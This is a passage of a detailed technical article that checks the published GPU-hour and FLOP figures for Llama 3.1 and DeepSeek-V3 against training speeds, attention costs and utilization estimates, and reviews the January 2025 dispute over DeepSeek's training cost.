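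The speed for long sequences supports this reading. At 131,072 tokens, even the smaller attention count adds two-thirds to the 6N. If 380 trillion FLOP/s covered only the 6N part, the chips would have been executing about 634 trillion, or 64 percent of peak, in what should be the least efficient configuration. This argument isn't conclusive, because Meta's training program stopped tokens from being compared with those of other documents in the same sequence, and many short documents packed together would need much less attention computation. However, Chu and colleagues point out that the other GPUs often have to wait for the one holding a very long document. When they profiled long-context jobs, the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest.

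The long-context stage used about 800 billion tokens. Meta lengthened the sequences from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens in six steps but did not publish how many tokens each step used. If all 800 billion had been at full length, the extra attention computation and lower speed would have added 1.0 to 1.9 million GPU-hours, again depending on how one counts attention. The true addition must be smaller because the earlier steps used shorter sequences.

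It's also unclear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion. In its overview, the team describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with an 8,192-token window, "followed by a continued pre-training stage" for longer texts, which suggests that the 800 billion are extra. But elsewhere it places the long texts in the final stages of pretraining, so they may already be counted. If they are extra, the run needed about 1.4 million more GPU-hours.

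Interruptions and ordinary attention would together be enough to explain the gap. Subtracting a tenth from the declared GPU-hours leaves 27.8 million. Dividing the training FLOP, including attention at 8,192 tokens, by those hours gives an average of 395 to 411 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, a range that includes Meta's 400. This assumes the largest loss to interruptions that Meta's statement permits. If less time was lost, the long-context stage would have to account for the rest of the gap.

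### Fewer GPUs, annealing and post-training

Meta increased the number of GPUs as training went on. Using fewer GPUs early does not in itself add GPU-hours, because half as many chips take twice as long. Each chip was faster in the smaller configuration, running at 430 trillion FLOP/s with 8,192 GPUs and 400 trillion with 16,384. The smaller configuration ran 64 copies of the model, each processing 32 sequences per step, while the larger ran 128 copies with 16 sequences each. With fewer sequences per copy, the idle time at the start and end of every step was larger relative to computing time. Chu and colleagues put it at 5 percent of computing time in the smaller configuration and 12 percent in the larger, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in speed. Training at 430 trillion FLOP/s takes fewer GPU-hours than training at 400 trillion, so accounting for the early period widens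 the gap between the published GPU-hours and the number calculated from the training FLOP.

But the speeds in the table are all for steps of 16 million tokens, and Meta used smaller steps for the first 2.87 trillion tokens, 18 percent of the total. It started with 4 million tokens per step and switched to 8 million after 252 million tokens. Meta didn't publish the speed for this phase. With 8 million tokens per step on 8,192 GPUs, each copy of the model would again get 16 sequences, and the speed should be around 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. On 16,384 GPUs, each copy would get eight, idle time would rise to about 23 percent, and the phase would take roughly half a million more GPU-hours. To explain the whole gap, the phase would have had to run at about 207 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, half the normal speed.

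Annealing, in which the learning rate falls to zero at the end of pretraining, adds too few GPU-hours to matter. The team says it covered the final 40 million tokens, which would be fewer than three training steps. That is hardly enough to lower the learning rate gradually or to average several copies of the model saved during annealing, as the team did. The figure may be a misprint for 40 billion, the number of tokens used in annealing experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model. Even 40 billion tokens at full context length would take under 0.2 million GPU-hours.

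Post-training turned the raw model into an assistant in six rounds. In each round, the team fine-tuned the model on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The team also used the latest model to generate new training data, typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and a separate reward model to select the best. Fine-tuning on example answers took 8,500 to 9,000 steps. If all six rounds took that many, each million tokens per step would add about 90,000 GPU-hours to the total, so fine-tuning would add relatively little at any ordinary number of tokens per step. The GPU-hours used to generate the answers can't be estimated, because the number of prompts is missing.

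| Possible explanation | GPU-hours it could add | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Up to 3.1 million | The 90% floor holding for the whole run |
| Attention, at 8,192 tokens | 1.1 to 2.2 million | Meta's 400 trillion FLOP/s including attention |
| Longer sequences | Up to 1.0 to 1.9 million | How many tokens Meta used at each length |
| Long-context tokens outside the 15.6 trillion | 0 or about 1.4 million | Which of Meta's two descriptions is right |
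| Smaller steps early on | Up to about 0.5 million | The number of GPUs at the time |
| Annealing | Under 0.2 million | 40 million or 40 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Probably small | Tokens per step |
| Generating post-training data | Unknown | The number of prompts, and whether the hours include it |

The possible explanations add up to well over 4.5 million hours, so the gap is no sign that a figure is wrong. However, the published information isn't enough to work out how many hours each cause accounts for.

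The model card doesn't settle this either. Meta defines training time as "the total GPU time required for training each model" but doesn't list the stages included. A note says that the token counts refer to pretraining data only. Taken literally, these statements mean that the hours may include post-training, while the token counts do not.

The model card's emissions figures can't serve as a further check on the GPU-hours, because Meta evidently calculated them from those hours. For every model, dividing the tons of CO2 by the energy used at the H100's rated 700 watts gives about 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

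### The 8B and 70B models

The same card lists 1.46 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.0 million for the 70B model. Meta says both models were trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Assuming 15 trillion, the implied utilization is low for both.

| Model | Training FLOP (6ND) | Declared GPU-hours | Average FLOP/s per GPU | Implied utilization | With attention at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
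| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 137 trillion | 14% | 16–18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 250 trillion | 25% | 27–29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 341 trillion | 34.5% | 36–37% |

If anything, smaller models should have higher utilization, because they need less splitting across chips. The first LLaMA 7B reached 43 percent on A100s, or about 135 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. If the GPU-hours reported for the 8B model are right, Meta's H100s did no more useful work per hour than its A100s had, although the H100's peak rate is three times as high.

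The most obvious explanation is that the GPU-hours cover more than pretraining. If tests, restarts and post-training took a fixed number of hours, they would add proportionally most to the smallest model's total, which matches the pattern in the table. But the extra hours are too many for fine-tuning to explain. At 400 trillion FLOP/s, pretraining the 8B model would take 0.5 million hours, leaving 0.96 million. At the same speed, those remaining hours would be enough to train the model on another 29 trillion tokens, nearly twice the number used in pretraining. The 70B model has 2.6 million hours left over, enough for another 9 trillion tokens.

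Meta did use the 8B model for experiments. To judge a new dataset, for example, the Llama Team trained a half-trained 8B model on 40 billion more tokens, 30 percent of them from the new data. One such test would take about 1,300 GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP/s, so it would take some 700 tests to account for the remainder, and there is no indication that Meta counted them in the released model's hours. Generating data could also use many GPU-hours while performing little arithmetic. Or Meta may have trained the small models inefficiently, perhaps on more GPUs than suited them, to finish sooner. It published no training speeds for them, so there is nothing to compare the hours with.

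The same uncertainty applies to the 405B model. If the hours for the small models include substantial work besides pretraining, the hours for the large one probably do too, since the same definition covers all three. Less of the 4.5 million hours would then be left for interruptions and attention. If the small models just ran slowly, their hours don't show whether Meta counted other work. The 30.84 million hours are best read as a fairly close upper limit on the GPU time for pretraining the 405B model, because anything Meta counted beyond pretraining has to fit into the hours left over from computing at the published speed. Those are 15 percent of the total, before any allowance for attention or interruptions.

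The FLOP figure certainly leaves out other work. To choose the model's size, the Llama Team trained a series of models with up to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. The largest of these runs would take about 7,000 GPU-hours at the 405B model's speed. Chu and colleagues also describe a multimodal phase, in which Meta added image processing while keeping the text model's parameters fixed. Llama 3.1 was a text-only release, so its GPU-hours probably exclude that phase, but the card includes nothing to confirm this.

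### How 39.3 million became the 405B figure

The card gives a total of 39.3 million GPU-hours for the three models (1.46 + 7.0 + 30.84), both in the last row of its table and at the start of the sentence above it. Three days after the release, Notebookcheck's *Meta unveils biggest, smartest, royalty-free Llama 3.1 405B AI* reported that training the 405B model alone had taken 39.3 million GPU-hours, which is 27 percent more than Meta's figure of 30.84 million. The article also attributes the emissions for all three models, 11,390 tons, to the 405B model, for which the card lists 8,930 tons.

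Checking utilization wouldn't expose the mistake, because 39.3 million hours gives 27 percent, which is low but quite possible for a large run. The mistake would nearly triple the gap, from 4.5 to 13 million hours, and anyone trying to explain it would look for stoppages and inefficiencies that never happened. The error matters most when other models are compared with this one, as when commentators compared its hours with DeepSeek-V3's.

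Other numbers in the article are inconsistent with 39.3 million GPU-hours. It reports "over 54 days" of pretraining on 16,384 GPUs, which would supply only 21.2 million GPU-hours in 54 days, little more than half of that figure. But the 54 days are only the period for which the Llama Team counted interruptions. Even without interruptions, 16,384 GPUs at 400 trillion FLOP/s each would have processed 12.6 trillion tokens in that time, not 15.6 trillion. The declared hours correspond to at least 78 days, and Meta engineers writing for @Scale (2024), a series of engineering conferences, described training "over a period of months".

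Notebookcheck also gives the training data as 16.55 trillion tokens. That number comes from the Llama Team's forecast of the ideal combination for its compute budget, which paired those tokens with a model of 402 billion parameters. This error does show up in a 6ND check, but the discrepancy is small. Training 405 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens would take 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 6 percent more than Meta declared.

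In a tutorial on distributed training, Jordan also writes that Meta trained the model in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, and gives the chip's FP8 peak, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, as its 16-bit peak. The two errors partly cancel. The shortened run alone would imply a utilization of 51 percent, well above anything in Meta's table, but doubling the peak lowers this to an unremarkable 26 percent.

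## DeepSeek-V3: do the 2.788 million GPU-hours fit the model?

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. It declared 2.788 million GPU-hours, less than a tenth of Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, in three stages:

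| Stage | GPU-hours (H800) | Days on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

DeepSeek priced the GPU-hours at $2 each and noted that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. This exclusion became the subject of a public dispute in January 2025.

DeepSeek-V3's smaller number of active parameters explains most of the difference in GPU-hours from Llama 3.1 405B. By the 6ND rule, Llama took 11.5 times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, and Meta declared 11.6 times as many GPU-hours, so the two companies' chips did almost the same amount of model arithmetic per declared hour. The comparison isn't quite even, because Meta's hours include stoppages and perhaps some later work, while DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in the faster FP8 format. But DeepSeek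 didn't need extraordinary efficiency to reach its total. *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*, a personal blog post, also credits the small number of active parameters, though it gives Llama only 20.7 million GPU-hours because it makes the familiar mistake of treating the 54 days covered by Meta's interruption records as the whole run.

### 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens

In May 2025, DeepSeek's engineers published a training speed in a paper about their hardware, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They timed the model's training with two ways of wiring the cluster's network. The 2,048 GPUs processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with the wiring DeepSeek had used for V3, and 272.5 billion with the other.

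A day on 2,048 GPUs is 49,152 GPU-hours, so a trillion tokens take

49,152 ÷ 0.2728 ≈ 180,200 GPU-hours

When DeepSeek released the model, it said pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours, the published pretraining figure. As with LLaMA 65B, the published hours seem to have been calculated by multiplying a rate by a number of tokens.

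The published daily rate appears to include no allowance for interruptions. Zhao and colleagues give 19.926 seconds per training step, and each step covered 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens. A cluster running these steps back to back for 24 hours would process 272.80 billion tokens, which equals the published rate. The paper also splits the step into forward and backward computation, waiting time and the parameter update, which add up to 19.90 seconds. That leaves almost no time for other work, such as saving a copy of the model, and none for replacing a broken machine.

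The exact product could still be a coincidence. Suppose DeepSeek took the total from its logs, divided it by 14.8 and rounded the result to the nearest thousand. Counting in whole thousands, any of the 15 totals from 2,657,000 to 2,671,000 would give 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so the chance of hitting exactly 2,664,000 would be about one in 15. The declared hours would then include downtime, but the original run would have had to go faster between stoppages than the cluster did in the published test. With 5 percent downtime, for instance, it would have had to process about 287 billion tokens a day between stoppages. The test might have used different software from the original run, though Zhao and colleagues don't mention any difference.

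It's also possible that the run lost very little time. DeepSeek reported that a sudden rise in the error never forced it to return to an earlier copy of the model, which the OPT engineers had to do repeatedly. Hardware failures may still have interrupted the run. Zhao and colleagues list intermittent network disconnections, crashed machines and memory errors among the problems of large clusters, and say that such failures often force time-consuming restarts.

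The missing allowance is probably small. If DeepSeek's run had been interrupted as often per GPU-hour as Meta's Llama 3.1 run, it would have had 50 to 60 interruptions. Meta's figures imply that each took at most 17 minutes, so DeepSeek would have lost up to 16 hours, or about 33,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek also used smaller steps early in training, starting with 3,072 sequences per step and increasing the number over the first 469 billion tokens. Each step includes about two seconds of waiting regardless of its size, so a steady increase would have added roughly 10,000 GPU-hours. Together, the interruptions and smaller steps come to less than 2 percent of the declared hours. If the job had been running little more than half the time, as OPT's was, the total would have risen to at least 4.5 million GPU-hours.

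### Three FLOP totals for the same training

With 37 billion active parameters, the 6ND rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP. The architecture is public, so readers can also work out the attention that the rule omits. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares two tokens by multiplying lists of 192 numbers, then uses the result to weight a list of 128 numbers. For one token in a sequence of 4,096, the forward pass through all layers takes

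2 × 4,096 × 128 × (192 + 128) × 61 ≈ 20.5 billion FLOP

The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, which brings the total to 61.4 billion. This non-causal count includes unnecessary comparisons with later tokens. The causal count leaves them out and is half as large, at 30.7 billion.

*An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture*, part of a 2026 series of performance analyses, gives 36,625,618,432 active parameters. After a comparison with the files that DeepSeek released, it puts the total at 671,026,419,200. The active count excludes the input embedding and includes the output head, the matrix that turns the last layer's result into a prediction. For this count, the rule gives 219.8 billion FLOP per token, and adding causal attention brings the sum to 250.5 billion. Zhao and colleagues list approximately 250 billion, so DeepSeek also counted attention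 as causal, and outsiders can reproduce its figure from the model's design alone.

For the non-causal count, the paper gives only a speed, 432 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. The causal speed is 385 trillion, and multiplying the causal count by the ratio of the two speeds gives a non-causal count of about 280 billion FLOP per token. The last two columns of the table show each total divided by the FLOP the GPUs could have performed in 2.664 million GPU-hours at peak rate.

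| Count | Billion FLOP per token | FLOP for 14.8 trillion tokens | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND, 37 billion parameters | 222 | 3.29 × 10^24 | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| With causal attention | 250 | 3.70 × 10^24 | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| With non-causal attention | 280 | 4.14 × 10^24 | 43.7% | 21.8% |

The highest total is 26 percent above the lowest, although all three are for the same training. For Llama 3.1 405B, full attention added only about 8 percent, even though its sequences were twice as long. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the parameters used per token but not the comparisons between tokens, so attention makes up a larger share of the work. A published FLOP total for a model like DeepSeek-V3 is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states how it counted attention.

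All three totals omit a module that DeepSeek trained alongside the main model to predict one token further ahead. The module uses about 1.6 billion parameters per token, including a second pass through the output head, and counting it would add roughly 4 percent to the causal count. Recomputation adds about 5 percent to the hardware FLOP, because DeepSeek repeated some small matrix multiplications in the attention layers and efficient attention software repeats the token comparisons during the backward pass.

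### Dividing by a BF16 or an FP8 peak

Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of 38.94 percent with the causal count and 43.73 percent with the non-causal one. Both percentages are relative to the H100's BF16 peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* confirms that the H800 has the same computational power as the H100 and differs only in its lower network bandwidth. Using the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, would halve both percentages.

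Neither peak suits a run that mixed formats. DeepSeek did most matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept the token comparisons, the output head and the part that chooses experts in 16-bit or longer formats. These make up about 37 billion of the 250 billion FLOP per token, or 15 percent. One can give each part its own peak rate and calculate the shortest time in which a GPU could process one token:

- BF16 and longer: 37 billion FLOP at 989 trillion per second take 37 microseconds.
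- FP8: 213.5 billion FLOP at 1,979 trillion per second take 108 microseconds.

At 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, a GPU actually spent 648 microseconds on each token. The ideal 145 microseconds are 22 percent of that.

But the 22 percent understates the engineers' efficiency, because Hopper chips can't sustain the full FP8 peak in this kind of training. FP8 numbers have so few bits that they cover only a narrow range, so DeepSeek divided its matrices into small blocks and gave each block its own scaling factor. The chip's matrix units can't apply these factors, so they have to pass partial results to the slower general-purpose cores, and Zhao and colleagues say this data movement reduces efficiency. The matrix units also keep only 13 fraction bits when they add up FP8 products, which can make large training runs unstable. *Memory*, another post in the 2026 series, counts each FP8 operation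 as half a BF16 operation and calls this optimistic on Hopper for the same reason. This count also leaves out the time needed to convert numbers into FP8.

Newer hardware has similar limits. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* combined an 8-bit format with faster communication between chips to train DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's B200, a chip from the generation after Hopper. Together, the two changes fell far short of doubling the training speed. PyTorch warns that for small matrices, converting to the 8-bit format can take as much time as the format saves.

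The BF16 percentage is useful for comparing DeepSeek-V3 with models trained entirely in 16-bit formats, as long as readers remember that part of DeepSeek-V3's training speed came from FP8. It is a poor measure of how close the chips came to their limit.

FP8 also weakens the check on the declared hours. At the data-sheet rates for each format, pretraining would have taken at least 600,000 GPU-hours, so the declared figure is nearly 4.5 times the minimum. For Llama 3.1 405B the ratio was 2.9. If DeepSeek had declared only 1.33 million hours, half the figure it published, the mixed-format utilization would have been 45 percent. That would be surprisingly good on this hardware, but arithmetic alone couldn't rule it out. The evidence for 2.664 million hours therefore depends partly on the published step time, which also comes from DeepSeek.

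### Why outside estimates range from 20 to 40 percent

In January 2025, before DeepSeek published its own MFU, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated V3's pretraining at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its utilization at 23 percent. DeepSeek's figure is 38.9 percent, and two assumptions explain the difference. Epoch AI used the 6ND rule without attention, which lowers the percentage to 34.6. It also divided by an FP8 peak of 1,500 trillion FLOP/s, which lowers it further to 23. That peak assumes that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, a slower card for ordinary servers. Zhao and colleagues later stated that the cluster used the faster SXM version. With that chip's FP8 peak, Epoch AI's method gives 17 percent.

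Costello (2025), in *Cost and Efficiency of DeepSeek*, also arrived at 23 percent. He writes for Ceramic, a company that sells competing training software. He took 755 trillion FLOP/s as the H800's peak, half of Epoch AI's FP8 figure, which suggests that he too had the PCIe card in mind. He estimated V3's utilization indirectly, starting from 28 percent for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, and estimating that V3 was 88 percent as efficient. Those two numbers give nearly 25 percent, but dividing V3's 6ND total by its pretraining hours and by twice 755 trillion does give 23. The agreement between Costello and Epoch AI adds little support for either estimate, since both used a peak rate for a chip that DeepSeek didn't have.

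Costello also claims that Ceramic's software can reach 60 percent utilization on H100s, two to three times DeepSeek's. His figure of nearly 80 percent for the A100, which has no FP8 mode, suggests that the 60 percent is measured against the BF16 peak. If so, he is comparing it with a DeepSeek percentage measured against the FP8 peak. Against the SXM chip's BF16 peak, V3's 6ND utilization is 35 percent, and Ceramic's would be 1.7 times as high.

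*DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* gives the lowest estimate, 20.2 percent, with the right version of the chip. DeepSeek reserved up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor blocks for communication. The post subtracts these blocks, which lowers the FP8 peak from 2,000 to 1,700 trillion FLOP/s and raises the percentage from 17 to 20.2. The result is a reasonable measure of how well the remaining blocks did, but it isn't an MFU in the usual sense. The same deduction explains why the post's BF16 equivalent, 40.4 percent, is above the 34.6 percent in the table of FLOP totals.

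Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3* gives the estimates closest to DeepSeek's own. It counts the operations layer by layer, with causal attention and the BF16 peak, and reports 37.2 percent, a corrected figure of 36.2 percent and an upper bound of 39.0 percent. DeepSeek later used the same assumptions, so the results should match. The printed formulas and dimensions actually give 39.0 percent, the figure reported as an upper bound. The two lower figures probably come from a unit error. They are about as far below 39.0 percent as they would be if the calculation had used 1,024 instead of 1,000 two or three times, and the printed version does divide by 1,024 at one point.

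| Estimate | Operations counted | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | With causal attention | 989 (BF16) | 38.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | With non-causal attention | 989 (BF16) | 43.7% |
| Baobao Algorithm Notes | With causal attention | 989.5 (BF16) | 36.2–39.0% |
| Epoch AI | 6ND | 1,500 (FP8, PCIe card) | 23% |
| Costello | Scaled from DeepSeek-V2 | 755 (probably BF16, PCIe card) | 23% |
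| *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* | 6ND | 1,700 (FP8, reduced for communication) | 20.2% |

An estimate in the other direction, from hours to operations, had a larger error. In *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter replying to artemium multiplied 2.8 million GPU-hours by an FP8 peak of 1,400 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 40 percent, and got about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly double the 6ND total. Forty percent is a common assumption for large BF16 runs, but with this FP8 peak the correct value would have been about 23 percent. The same comment gives the active parameters and the approximate number of tokens, and applying 6ND to those would have avoided the error.

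### The 119,000 hours for longer texts

After pretraining, DeepSeek extended the length of text the model could handle in two phases of 1,000 steps each. The first phase used 1,920 sequences of 32,768 tokens per step, and the second used 480 sequences of 131,072 tokens. Each phase therefore processed 62.9 billion tokens, for a total of about 126 billion. At 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the two phases would have taken less than 23,000 GPU-hours, but DeepSeek reported 119,000.

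Attention accounts for most of the difference. With causal attention, each token requires 465 billion FLOP in the first phase and 1,202 billion in the second, compared with 250 billion in pretraining. The lower half of the table shows how long the operations would take at the pretraining speed and the average speed implied by the declared hours.

| | Causal attention | Non-causal attention |
|---|---|---|
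| FLOP per token, 32,768-token phase | 465 billion | 711 billion |
| FLOP per token, 131,072-token phase | 1,202 billion | 2,185 billion |
| FLOP for both phases | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1.82 × 10^23 |
| GPU-hours at pretraining speed | 76,000 | 117,000 |
| Average speed implied by 119,000 hours | 245 trillion FLOP/s | 425 trillion FLOP/s |
| Share of BF16 peak | 25% | 43% |

The non-causal prediction is within 2 percent of the declared hours. This is more likely a coincidence than a sign that the training program computed the unnecessary half of the comparisons. The GPUs probably ran more slowly in the extension phases than in pretraining. Token comparisons, which DeepSeek did not do in FP8, made up 12 percent of the causal FLOP in pretraining but 53 percent and then 82 percent in the two extension phases. There were also far fewer sequences to pass through the cluster's pipeline of layers, so the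 GPUs probably spent more of each step waiting. A drop from 39 to 25 percent of the BF16 peak is plausible under those conditions.

Context extension added 4.5 percent to DeepSeek's pretraining hours but less than 1 percent to its tokens. Someone who applied only the 6ND rule to this stage would get a utilization below 7 percent and might conclude that the hours covered something else.

The 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training are harder to test. They amount to less than two and a half hours on the full cluster, enough to process 28 billion tokens at pretraining speed. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model in two passes over 1.5 million examples, which would fit within that total even if the examples averaged 9,000 tokens each. But post-training also included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores. DeepSeek didn't publish how many answers the model wrote,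 so we can't calculate how many GPU-hours this step should have taken.

### What speed the cluster could reach

Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting its GPU-hours, and considered the declared figure "if anything high" for a model of this design. It attributed the long training time to communication between GPUs. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines, so in almost every layer a token's data had to travel to other GPUs and back.

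Epoch AI estimated the traffic for one leg of that journey, from each token's own GPU to its eight experts in the forward pass. Each token is a list of 7,168 numbers at two bytes each, and 58 of the 61 layers have experts. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 10^20 bytes. If all of it went over the network between machines, at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, it would take 11 days. The results also have to come back, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. Epoch AI concluded that communication alone could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.

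Two of DeepSeek's design choices cut the traffic. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model sends each token to experts in at most four machines, and each machine receives the token only once and passes it on internally over faster links. That halves Epoch AI's estimate. The outgoing data travel in FP8, which halves that part again, while the returning data stay in 16 bits. With both changes, the exchanges would take about 17 days in total at the same network speed, and DeepSeek scheduled most of them to happen while the GPUs were computing.

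The GPUs still sat idle for 2.06 of the 19.9 seconds in each step, about 10 percent, as the pipeline filled and emptied. Up to 15 percent of each chip's processor blocks were reserved for communication. Given these losses and the overhead of FP8, it is unsurprising that utilization was far below the mixed-format peak.

The 2026 series mentioned above, *DeepSeek-V3*, builds a roofline model, which calculates the best performance that the chips and network allow, and then adds corrections to bring it closer to real training. *Memory* checks whether the model would fit on the declared cluster. Without any splitting or recomputation, training would need more than 100 times the memory of a single GPU. With a reconstruction of DeepSeek's published methods, each of the 2,048 GPUs has about 18 of its 80 gigabytes of memory left for temporary data. Some details of the reconstruction are guesses, because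 DeepSeek didn't describe everything, but the result shows that the cluster was large enough for the model.

Other companies now train DeepSeek-V3's design to test their systems. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, added the model as a large-scale pretraining test in version 6.0, according to *DeepSeek-V3*, and NVIDIA has submitted a result. These tests can show what speed is attainable, but they are not fully comparable with two months on H800s because they use newer chips and short runs.

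In a test by Nebius, a cloud provider, training the DeepSeek-V3 design on 256 B200s, MFU rose by up to about 65 percent when DeepEP replaced the standard communication software. DeepSeek wrote DeepEP for its own models and later released it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose internal links are slower than the H100's. If its own software raised MFU as much on those chips, the same pretraining with standard software would have taken around 4.4 million GPU-hours.

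## January 2025 onward: the dispute over what DeepSeek's figure left out

DeepSeek gave $5.576 million as the cost of training V3, not of developing it. In the introduction to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour, multiplied that by 2.788 million GPU-hours and called the result its total training costs. The next sentence specifies that these costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leave out earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms or data. The abstract gives the 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model's "full training" but omits both the dollar figure and the exclusion.

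Converting the GPU-hours to dollars gives readers nothing more to check. At $3 an hour, the same training would have cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek may not have rented the chips, since its report refers to "our cluster" and SemiAnalysis believes that the company mostly runs its own data centers. Buying 2,048 GPUs at $30,000 each, a market price for the H100, would have cost $61 million, eleven times the figure for the run. But DeepSeek still had the GPUs when V3 was finished, so charging their full price to two months of training would overstate its cost. SemiAnalysis objects that the $6 million leaves out the cost of owning the hardware, but a market rent should cover most of that, because it spreads the cost of chips, electricity and buildings over the hours of use.

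### How the cost of a run became the cost of a model

The blogger Simon Willison considered the training cost by far the most interesting detail of the December release. In a post titled *DeepSeek-V3*, he concluded that it was now possible to "train a frontier-class model" for less than $6 million. That is accurate if "train" means only the final run. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that a model this capable was supposed to require a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs.

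Investors reacted a month later to a different model, R1, which DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3 and trained it to reason at length before answering. The company gave no training cost for R1, so journalists used V3's. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported that DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 for $6 million on 2,048 GPUs. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* also used V3's cost for R1. It also said that Nvidia had lost a record $600 billion of market value in one day, a fall of about 17 percent. Investors reasoned that AI companies might need far fewer chips if a leading model cost so little.

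Comparisons with other models also became more extreme. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts V3's cost at a fiftieth of what comparable models cost, which implies about $280 million for each of them. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million, eleven times as much as V3. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's".

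People disputing DeepSeek's figure made four different claims: that the reported GPU-hours were false, that they were true but covered only the final run, that DeepSeek owned far more chips than it had named, and that it had relied on other companies' models for part of the work. They often treated evidence for one claim as proof of another.

### Whether the GPU-hours were false

Epoch AI noted a "surprising amount of skepticism" about V3's reported GPU-hours and considered it unfounded. One reason for the doubts was that V3 does much better on benchmarks than Llama 3 70B, which took around twice as much compute. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's newer architecture and perhaps to better data, about which it knew less.

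DeepSeek also had a motive to make its compute look small, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in early January in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He wrote that American companies like to show off the size of their clusters, while a Chinese company short of chips would prefer to show how much it can do with less. Lambert still used the declared hours as a real measure of DeepSeek's efficiency.

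A motive for understating the figure isn't evidence that DeepSeek did so, and nobody has produced such evidence. DeepSeek could have hidden its compute more easily by leaving the hours out, as it did for R1 that January. The declared hours also fit the model's design and the training speed that DeepSeek later published. Amodei accepted the figure but noted that outsiders can't verify the number of tokens.

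### What the official training leaves out

The claim that the figure is true but covers only part of the cost had the most support, including from DeepSeek. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, analysts at Bank of America called the $5.58 million "misleading" because it omitted research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded nearly the same items. Lambert first wrote that the cited numbers were "not yet true", then added a note that he meant the public's reading of them, since DeepSeek had explicitly stated the limits.

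Lambert estimated that the pretraining experiments for V3 took two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported. That would be 5.6 to 11.2 million GPU-hours, or $11 million to $22 million at $2 an hour. He had no data from DeepSeek and reasoned from common practice, in which a laboratory tests ideas on thousands of small models, typically with 1 to 7 billion parameters, before a large run. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to find the post-training method for one release, Tülu 3. The estimate is physically possible, because the 2,048 GPUs that trained V3 could have run that many hours of experiments in four to seven and a half months. It also fits Epoch AI's later finding, based on company disclosures, that final runs took a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined.

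As an example of excluded work, SemiAnalysis cited multi-head latent attention, a way of compressing the data that a model keeps in memory about earlier text. DeepSeek took several months to develop it, using both staff time and GPU-hours. DeepSeek had already used the technique in V2, released in May 2024, so anyone adding up the full cost of V3 would have to decide how much of that research to assign to V2, V3 and every later model that uses it. There is no single right way to divide it, which is one reason developers report the final run.

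During post-training, DeepSeek also trained V3 on the outputs of an early model in the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek declared for post-training are too few to include building that model, and Lambert noted that the published total does not account for it.

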